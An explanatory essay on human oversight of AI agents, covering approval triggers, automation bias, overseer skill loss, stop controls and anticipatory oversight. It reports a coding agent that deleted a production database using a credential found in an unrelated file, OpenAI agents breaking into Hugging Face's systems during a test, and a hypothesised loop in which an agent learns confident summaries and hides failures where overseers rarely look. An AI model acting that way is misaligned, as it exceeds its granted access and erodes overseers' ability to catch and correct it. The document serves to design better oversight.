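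### A trigger list for the night shift

Using IMDA's four kinds of trigger, the hypothetical company might write this list:

| Action | Does it wait for the engineer? | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | Only from the third restart of the same service in an hour (atypical) | The agent stops restarting it and calls a second engineer |
| Reroute traffic around a failing router | No, because waiting could keep customers offline | The change goes ahead, and the engineer reviews it afterwards |
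| Change a setting | Yes, if it affects security, payments or customer records (high-stakes); other changes go into a morning batch | The high-stakes setting stays as it was |
| Delete storage | Always (irreversible) | The volume stays, and the agent adds temporary storage and calls a second engineer |
| Change anything during the monthly payroll run | Yes, at the request of the head of infrastructure (user-defined) | The agent postpones the change |
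| Do anything the list does not cover | Always | The agent does nothing and calls a second engineer |

If two entries apply, the agent follows the stricter one. A request to delete storage would include the exact volume name, its most recent files, the date of the last tested backup, and any earlier step that night that changed the volume's contents. The storage system would supply this information. The request would also include what the agent will do if the engineer refuses, and would stay open for 30 minutes, since the engineer needs about eight minutes to wake up and review it.

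A seemingly minor setting change in the morning batch could cause trouble at 3 a.m., before anyone has reviewed it. The company might accept this risk where the agent can restore the old setting automatically, and move any setting that proves harmful into the group that waits for a person's approval.

### What a framework would specify

The NIST and EU frameworks allow a list of actions that need human approval but do not require one. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks more generally for giving little attention to whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision point. An extension to the frameworks would add four controls for each type of action an agent can take. Singapore's framework already includes much of this.

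| Control | Already in Singapore's framework? | What the extension would add |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Yes, four kinds with examples | A written list for each agent, which software enforces |
| Content of a request | In part: short, clear and open about the risk | The exact action, its combined effect with earlier steps, and evidence from outside the agent |
| Minimum review time | No | A period for which the request must stay open, based on how long slower overseers need |
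| Default when no one answers | Yes, denial when approval fails | A default for each type of action, with a safe fallback |

IMDA does suggest tracking how quickly people respond, which may expose hurried approvals afterwards, but does not guarantee anyone enough time beforehand.

A framework could let each organisation set its own minimum review time, but require it to base that minimum on measurements of how long a review takes. Someone could still let the time pass and approve without reading. But the volunteers who saw the fullest requests took at least twice as long to decide as those who saw a short description, so a framework that required more detailed requests without also requiring more time could leave overseers with no chance to read them.

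## What happens to the person who oversees

An engineer with enough time and a clear request can still make a bad decision, and may get worse at the job the longer the agent does most of the work. Research on automation describes three effects that could cause this, the first of which is automation bias. The second is that people who only watch a system tend to lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening in the system and what it means. The third is that, over months or years, they may lose skills they no longer use.

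### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about people who supervised automated industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that automation removes the easy parts of an operator's job and can make the difficult parts harder. The operator still has to take over when something goes wrong, and that takes more skill than usual.

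Skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. After years of only monitoring the plant, an expert may perform like a beginner when taking over. Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice does not make up for this. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. At the hypothetical company, today's on-call engineer spent years repairing faults, but a new engineer may only ever have approved the agent's repairs.

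Situation awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over without warning must decide with very little information. The engineer whose phone rings at 2 a.m. is in that position, so they spend most of the eight minutes they need understanding the fault.

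Having the engineer watch a screen all night would not solve this. According to studies Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a service has a memory leak and the agent restarts it every hour, the screen will look normal until restarts no longer work.

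Bainbridge explains how these effects could arise but reports no experiment on situation awareness. The driving studies are consistent with this explanation, since drivers who were holding a device took over more slowly, although having their hands full probably explains part of the delay.

Bainbridge also saw that if a company automates decisions because a computer makes them faster and better than people do, a person can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. This difficulty applies directly to AI.

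### Faults that look fine

Automation bias comes partly from how people handle routine decisions. Mitchell and colleagues explain it by distinguishing fast thinking, which relies on rules of thumb, from slow, deliberate thinking. People mostly use fast thinking for routine decisions and do not easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. An engineer who has approved thirty harmless restarts is likely to treat the next request the same way, even if it is a deletion.

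The most informative recent experiment on overseeing an agent tested whether people would find faults that automatic checks had missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short Python programming tasks and a coding agent to do them with. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, it made an error that the automatic checks caught. In the other two, its code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements.

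Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check the code. In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

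| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In five cases, participants had the evidence on the screen but did not realise what it meant. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

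The experiment cannot show how much of this was automation bias. No group looked for the same defects in code from another person, and some defects were hard to find, with success ranging from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The experiment also lasted a single session, so it cannot show whether overseers get worse over months. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize controlled research on oversight more generally for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. That criticism partly applies here, because the tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects. One participant said the stakes felt low and that they would check more in serious work.

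A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared people and AI working together with each working alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but better than people alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

This is a reason not to assume that adding a person always improves a decision, but it does not show that oversight is useless. In the most demanding form of effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, the person and the AI do better together than either could alone. In less demanding forms, the person catches the AI's errors or takes over when it fails. An engineer who wrongly refuses a dozen harmless restarts but stops one disastrous deletion may lower the average accuracy of decisions and still save the company.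 The experiments also mostly studied people making decisions with an AI system's help, which is different from supervising an agent that acts by itself.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

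Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021, using it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the periods of about three months before and after the tool was introduced. The examinations covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, who averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

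This was not a randomised comparison, so another change may explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, the mix of patients and other trends over time as possible explanations. The clinics' workload also rose, from 795 examinations to 1,382. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists.

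Another result makes the fall harder to interpret. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the tool was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that busier doctors missed more of them.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline, measured by the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period of AI use.

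| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods. The trial could have missed a modest effect, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

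Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps detection falls while people are used to having help and recovers once the help is gone. This is only slightly reassuring for an overseer, because the engineer has to take over from an agent that the company still uses every night.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. That seems a more plausible cause than lost skill, because doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. It is harder to say what this means for the engineer, but the doctors still did every examination themselves, so an engineer who only approves repairs could lose more skill than they did.

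### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in a position paper from August 2026. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task.
2. The agent collects the evidence, makes the plan and does the work, so people get less practice at all three.
3. These abilities weaken, and long series of approvals tire people as well.
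4. More capable agents need help less often, and the cases that still need a person are the rare and difficult ones.
5. Overseers are therefore least prepared when their judgment matters most.

They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". The third step has the weakest support. Anthropic's experiment is evidence of approval fatigue within a session, but much of the evidence for a lasting decline concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays. The colonoscopy results also conflict. Settling the matter would take a study that follows the same overseers of agents for months.

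*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents performed better when a person could review and steer them than when they worked alone. Those agents had substantial weaknesses for a person to correct, so the benefit may be smaller with better agents.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could turn the decline into a feedback loop. Suppose the hypothetical company sends the engineer's answers back to the agent's developer. The engineer, when tired, approves a deletion with a confident two-line summary and refuses another because its long explanation lists several doubts. If the developer trains the agent to win approvals, the agent will tend to write short, confident summaries. These give the engineer less reason to look closely, which leads to more careless approvals and more training that favors such summaries. An agent that could predict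 which actions its overseer rarely inspects might even confine its failures to those actions.

Each step is plausible, and nobody has to intend the result. But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not demonstrate it in a working agent. The loop also depends on what the developer does with the approvals, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing against independent measures of oversight quality. In this case, the developer could at least check whether the deleted volume held only old logs before counting the approval as a success.

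Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. These are reasons to expect adapting to be difficult, but they don't prove that people will fail, and the Norwegian trial gives the objection some support. But if people adapted just by using agents, the frequent users in Dissanayake's experiment should have found more of the silent defects, and they did not.

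Mitchell and colleagues give a convincing reply to the argument that better tools would be enough. They partly agree, but explanations can be wrong, can increase trust without good reason, and take attention to read. No interface can shorten an engineer's shift. Similarly, better design of the approval requests that Hossain and colleagues tested helped a great deal but still left a serious problem.

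The last objection is that alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. The second point is weak, because a legal requirement does not show that oversight is useful. A better reply is that a well-aligned agent can still be wrong about what is on a storage volume. But the objection will get stronger if such errors become very rare. At some point, a company might reasonably decide to run the agent without live review, which would be better than paying a half-asleep engineer to approve everything.

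### Training and awareness

Frameworks mainly address these effects through training. The NIST framework calls for proficient operators, and the EU AI Act calls for competent overseers who remain aware of automation bias. IMDA goes into more detail, recommending that overseers be taught about an agent's common failures, such as relying on outdated policies. It also notes that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. As an example, it cites X0PA, a recruitment software company that trains users to recognise when its agents have misread an unusual career path.

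IMDA also covers skill loss, so it is hard to claim that frameworks have overlooked the problem. It says that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks on which new staff used to learn, and that eventually nobody may know how to carry out a critical process when an agent breaks down. It advises organisations to identify the core capabilities of each job and give people enough training and experience to keep them, but leaves each organisation to decide how much is enough. Professional bodies can be more specific. The European endoscopy society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* has requirements for both acquiring and maintaining competence.

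Awareness is the weakest of these measures because people can know about a problem and still fail to act on it. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants at the start that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, but the participants still missed most of the silent defects. In earlier interviews for the same project, one regular AI user admitted to accepting work without evaluating it and called this "more of a discipline problem". The limits on attention that Bainbridge described also apply to people who know about them.

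Feedback on a person's own mistakes may work better. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because their checks were better targeted, though practice could explain some of the improvement. Their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 before, 4.09 after), so they were still poor judges of when they had missed something.

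The effect of seeing a failure may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint. If it holds, it matters for the night-shift engineer, because most of the work they see is correct.

None of this evidence tests training about automation bias, which may do some good but could also backfire. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea, that a solution can make a problem worse, to the human factors field's reliance on training and procedures. For example, a company might use an engineer's training certificate to justify giving that engineer twice as many approvals to handle.

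### Staffing and competence

An extension to the frameworks would add requirements for how organisations staff oversight. Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research to propose most of these requirements, but their paper tests none of them.

| Provision | What the hypothetical company would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workload limit | Cap the requests each engineer reviews in a shift, and call a second engineer above the cap | Indirect, from falling refusal rates in long sessions |
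| Breaks and rotation | Limit continuous reviewing, and move engineers between overseeing the agent and other work | Indirect, from research on attention; only proposed for overseers of agents |
| Regular practice without AI | Have engineers diagnose and repair some faults themselves each month | Proposed since 1983; the colonoscopy results are mixed |
| Separation of roles | Give the decision on a deletion to someone who gains nothing from approving it | Proposed only |

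*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports a workload limit like the one in the EDPS checklist. It treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and finds that safety is highest when the system sends people only some of its actions. The limit needs a rule for requests that exceed it. If the agent could go ahead with those without approval, a bad deletion would get through most easily on a busy night.

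The advantage of breaks, rotation and separation of roles over awareness training is that, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, they do not depend on the overseer's judgment in the moment. This matters because people who have stopped checking properly may feel confident, as the participants in the coding experiment did.

The value of practice is harder to assess. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impossible. Yet the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the tool arrived, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that fall, regular practice did not prevent it. Practice probably matters more for new engineers, who still need to learn how to repair a fault. Simulated faults should vary, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has anticipated.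 Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

Separation of roles addresses the overseer's motives. An engineer who refuses a deletion at 2 a.m. may have to spend the next two hours freeing up disk space by hand, and may lose a bonus if a service goes down in the meantime. Robodebt showed how volume targets can stop people from using their formal authority. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. A small company may not have a disinterested engineer available at that hour, but it can pay for the extra work and leave refused repairs out of the bonus calculation.

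All this costs money, and it will look wasteful if the agent rarely makes a mistake. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get little practice. A company can reasonably decline to pay for that training, but it should then stop counting on the engineer's judgment when it estimates the remaining risk.

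## Stopping, overriding and reversing an action

Even a well-staffed company will sometimes notice a bad action late. What the overseer can still do depends on how far the action has got. At the hypothetical company, the engineer might intervene in four ways:

| Intervention | On the night shift | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Block an action | Refuse a deletion before it starts | A long enough decision window, and software that holds the command until the engineer answers |
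| Override an output | Replace the agent's diagnosis with the engineer's own, so that a different repair follows | A better answer than the agent's, and systems that act on the engineer's version |
| Halt the system | Stop the agent from taking any further action | A control that works without the agent's cooperation, authority to use it, and a safe point at which to stop |
| Undo an effect | Restore a deleted volume | A copy of the earlier state, access to put it back, and little harm in the meantime |

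One intervention can't replace another. Halting the agent after it deletes the volume does not restore the volume, and if the engineer restores it while the agent is still running, the agent may delete it again.

### What NIST and the EU require

NIST's MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. The engineer could supersede the agent by doing the repairs by hand, disengage it by cutting off its access, or deactivate it, but none of these would restore a deleted volume. MANAGE 4.1 includes override and recovery as items in a monitoring plan.

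NIST's Playbook chapter *Manage* suggests setting thresholds for deactivation, keeping backup systems ready, working out the consequences for connected systems, preserving evidence, and deciding in advance when the system may return to service. Most of this suits a planned withdrawal better than an emergency, and the chapter does not specify how quickly a system should stop.

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Point (d) covers overriding or reversing the system's output. But an agent's output may be a command to delete something, and reversing that command afterwards does not restore what was deleted.

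Both texts leave the organisation to settle the practical questions:

- How fast must the system stop? Neither text limits the time between the engineer's command and the agent's last action.
- Who may stop it? NIST wants responsibilities "assigned and understood", and the Act requires overseers to have authority, but a company could still reserve a full shutdown for a manager who is asleep.
- What state is safe? The Act does not define one, and the answer may change from one repair to the next.
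- What happens to half-finished work? The agent may have moved half of the customer records to a new disk when the engineer stops it.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

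A recent US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Homeland security officials could order a shutdown when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. That power might matter in a national crisis, but officials would not use it for an incident involving one company's storage volume.

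### The cost of a late stop

The number of bad actions depends on how fast the system works and how long people take to stop it:

actions before the halt = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to halt)

Suppose an agent updates customer records five times a second and begins writing wrong addresses. Someone notices after 40 seconds, and halting the agent takes another 20. By then it has made 5 × 60 = 300 wrong updates. If an employee needs a minute to correct each one, the cleanup takes five hours.

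Halving the time to halt would prevent 50 of those updates, while halving the time to notice would prevent 100, so the company should spend money on a better alarm before a faster button. If it can tolerate only 50 wrong updates, noticing and halting must take no more than ten seconds in total. Someone who isn't already watching will rarely manage that, so software would have to trigger the halt.

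### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a fault in an automated trading system. The system did not use AI, but Knight's staff had the same problem as someone overseeing a fast AI agent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what happened.

In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock market, but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally stopped trading once it filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disabled that check. On 1 August, new orders reactivated it:

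- From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- At 9:30, the market opened. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from.
- Over the next 45 minutes, technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then failed in the same way as the eighth.
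- By the time the orders stopped, the system had made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

Knight was making roughly 1,500 trades a second, and its eventual loss averaged more than $10 million per minute of trading. Even a halt that took only 20 seconds to carry out would have let through another 30,000 trades. But Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect it from the market. Halting it also could not undo the trades already made, and those trades left Knight with billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

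Since 2011, the US market-access rule had required brokers with direct access to the market to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceeded pre-set credit or capital limits. Such controls are better than a stop button because they block an order before it reaches the market, even if nobody has noticed a fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, and sent no automatic alerts.

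Knight's compliance staff had nevertheless concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. Their assessment mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The market-access rule is a good model for AI frameworks because it requires automatic blocking, but Knight's failure suggests that a framework should also require organisations to test their controls against a malfunction.

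### PocketOS's nine seconds

Stopping an agent faster doesn't help when its first action does all the damage. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

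The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. It ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's software deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation.

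In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Aquino (2026) recounts that the deletion took nine seconds while Crane watched from his computer. Crane had the authority and competence to stop it, but not enough time.

The backups were in the same volume, and the most recent other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

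Railway did recover PocketOS's database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that volumes people deleted through the company's dashboard had stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but commands sent directly by software, including agents, had deleted them immediately. Another customer had apparently lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions had no grace period. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to these deletions. If it had done so earlier, PocketOS would probably have had a short outage instead of losing a weekend.

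### Why agents are harder to stop

Much of what agents do is difficult to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS met at most the first condition. Only Railway could restore the data, and by then the rental businesses had turned to emergency manual work.

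Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility, and put 115 of them in the least reversible class. That count may be too low, because the labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he agreed with only about half of the labels, and where he disagreed he usually chose a less reversible class.

Undoing an action can also destroy someone else's work. If the agent changes a settings file at 1 a.m. and an engineer adds an unrelated correction at 2 a.m., restoring the midnight version removes the correction along with the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with text files. Merging the versions preserved later edits to separate paragraphs but could not resolve overlapping ones.

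Resetting an agent does not undo its effects on the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own information and beliefs from the changes it has made outside itself. A developer can reload an earlier version of the agent's memory, but an email the agent sent will still be in someone's inbox, and at best the company can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends that before a rollback, software show people which steps it can restore and which effects it cannot. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that reversing effects outside the agent was rarer still.

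An agent may also have started other agents or scheduled later tasks, and these keep running after the engineer halts it. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises the Berkeley profile for agents because the profile's guidance on emergency shutdown assumes separate actions that people can review, whereas an agent's plan may unfold over time across several tools and sub-agents.

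Agents can also harm systems that their operator does not control. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face saw the attack but had no way to switch off the agents, and OpenAI, which did, was unaware that they were attacking.

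OpenAI had meant to isolate those agents, so a stop should not depend on an agent's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. On the night shift, that could be the hypothetical company, its cloud provider, or both.

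### When stopping does harm

A rule that encourages people to stop systems quickly could itself cause accidents. Suppose an agent is moving a customer database from a failing disk to a new one, and a nervous engineer halts it halfway. New orders go to one disk, old ones remain on the other, and the failing disk then stops working. The agent might have finished safely without the interruption. Escalator stop buttons carry a similar risk. Perez notes that a sudden, unnecessary stop can injure riders.

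A stop can also affect far more people than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and global access did not return until 1 July.

The objection is valid for abrupt, all-or-nothing stops, but that is a reason to build better ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends graduated intervention, which ranges from slowing an agent down to pausing it, isolating it and shutting it off. Developers can also divide the work to create more safe stopping points. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system that saves a checkpoint before each bounded step and reverses the step if it goes wrong. Some repairs will still be safer to finish than to interrupt, and the company should identify them before an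 engineer has to decide whether to stop one.

### What a framework would add

An extension to the frameworks would require organisations to test how long a stop takes, define a safe state for each kind of task, hold drills, and delay irreversible actions or carry them out in stages. For the night shift, with invented figures, the company might write:

| Requirement | The company's rule |
|---|---|
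| Tested stop time | The agent, and everything it has started, stops within 15 seconds of the engineer's command, even on a busy night |
| Safe state | A restart finishes; a database move pauses with the old copy still in use; a traffic change either finishes or returns to the old route |
| Drills | Every three months, an engineer at home halts the agent during a practice repair and restores a deleted test volume |
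| Staged commitment | A deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, and the agent has no permission to erase it sooner |

Drills matter because people may fail to use even an obvious control. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and got caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. An engineer with a stop button and written authority to use it could hesitate too, particularly if stopping the agent might take customers offline.

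Staged commitment would protect the company when an engineer approves the wrong deletion, but it would also delay freeing the storage. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user complained that a volume awaiting deletion still counted towards a storage limit and prevented a new installation. The night-shift agent usually deletes volumes because a disk is nearly full, so the company would need enough spare storage to last two days. Someone also has to notice a mistake before the 48 hours run out, so an engineer should check the list of pending deletions every morning.

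## Judgment exercised in advance

Some systems act too fast for anyone to review each decision or stop a bad one in time. People can still govern such a system through anticipatory oversight. They decide beforehand what it should pursue, which actions it may take, how much it may do, and when it must hand control back, and they revise those decisions on a schedule. Approval triggers and the automatic limits that US brokers must place on orders are examples.

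### A payment agent's limits

Suppose the hypothetical company has a second AI agent, which pays suppliers' invoices. The finance director lets it pay up to $500 at a time and $10,000 a day, with no new payees. The company's bank enforces all three limits, so the agent cannot get around them. If a fault makes every payment wrong and nobody notices for three days, the most the company can lose in payments is:

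$10,000 a day × 3 days = $30,000

This holds even if nobody reacts within seconds. The finance director exercised judgment earlier, when deciding that the company could survive a $30,000 mistake. If that is too much, the director can lower the daily limit, or reduce the maximum loss to $10,000 by having someone check the payments every day. The $500 limit does not change the maximum, but a fault would need at least 60 payments to reach it, which gives people more chances to notice. The ban on new payees should make the money easier to recover, because payments can only go to businesses the company knows.

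The calculation fails if the daily limit resets at midnight, because a fault that runs from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday spans four calendar days and can cost $40,000. The bank should therefore apply the limit to any 24-hour period. The calculation also leaves out indirect costs, such as a supplier halting deliveries because the agent paid someone else.

Numerical limits suit harm that comes in small units and adds up. They would help less with the night-shift agent, because even a single deletion could destroy the whole customer database. In that case, the company needs either an approval point or an agent without permission to delete.

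### Writing down what matters

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of anticipatory oversight, a philosophical one. It starts from the dilemma that reviewing every action takes away the autonomy that made the agent worth using, while reviewing only overall patterns may reveal harm after it has happened.

Their example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken, so no single refusal looks wrong. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The professor considers supervising students a central duty and would have objected to this pattern.

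Baum and colleagues would have the professor write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which the finance director could also use:

| Content | What it settles | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent pursues, and what comes first in a conflict | Pay correct invoices on time, with accuracy before speed |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools, data and outside parties are in scope | The three limits |
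| Considerations | What to weigh when the rules leave a choice open | Small suppliers may depend on prompt payment |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must defer to a person | An invoice does not match the order |

The person then inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and lets the agent continue. Some reviews come at the end of a working period, some cover months of work to find patterns, and some follow a change in the person's role. People also learn what they care about by inspecting the agent's work. The professor might not have thought to write down that students come first until a week of refusals made it obvious.

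This oversight is meant to complement live intervention, since the escalation triggers bring a person back in. But Baum and colleagues accept that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, and that inspection takes a lot of time and attention. An engineer who skims approval requests could just as easily skim a monthly log.

A more awkward limitation is that their account of responsibility covers only one person supervising one or more agents. They leave shared oversight and institutions for further work. A risk framework could adopt the agenda fairly easily, but because such frameworks mostly address organisations, it would still have to specify who in the organisation is responsible for it.

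### The argument of "The Ineliminable Anchor"

Could a company eventually automate the inspections too? Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that it could automate a great deal of checking but never remove human judgment altogether. An "anchor" is a point where outside information, or a standard that people have authorised, enters an autonomous system. The argument runs roughly as follows:

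1. To establish whether a system still serves its goal, a person or a machine must compare its behaviour with a trusted reference.
2. Two situations can leave identical internal records even though the system serves its goal in one and has departed from it in the other.
3. A monitor that reads only that record must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong once. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help.
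4. In such cases the missing reference must come from outside the record.
5. No general method can certify in advance that any given system will keep its goal forever, so some checks must take place during operation.
6. If a system serves human purposes, its goal needs the authority of a person or institution entitled to set and revise it.
7. Human judgment is therefore a structural requirement for setting and revising goals, even when machines do the routine checking.

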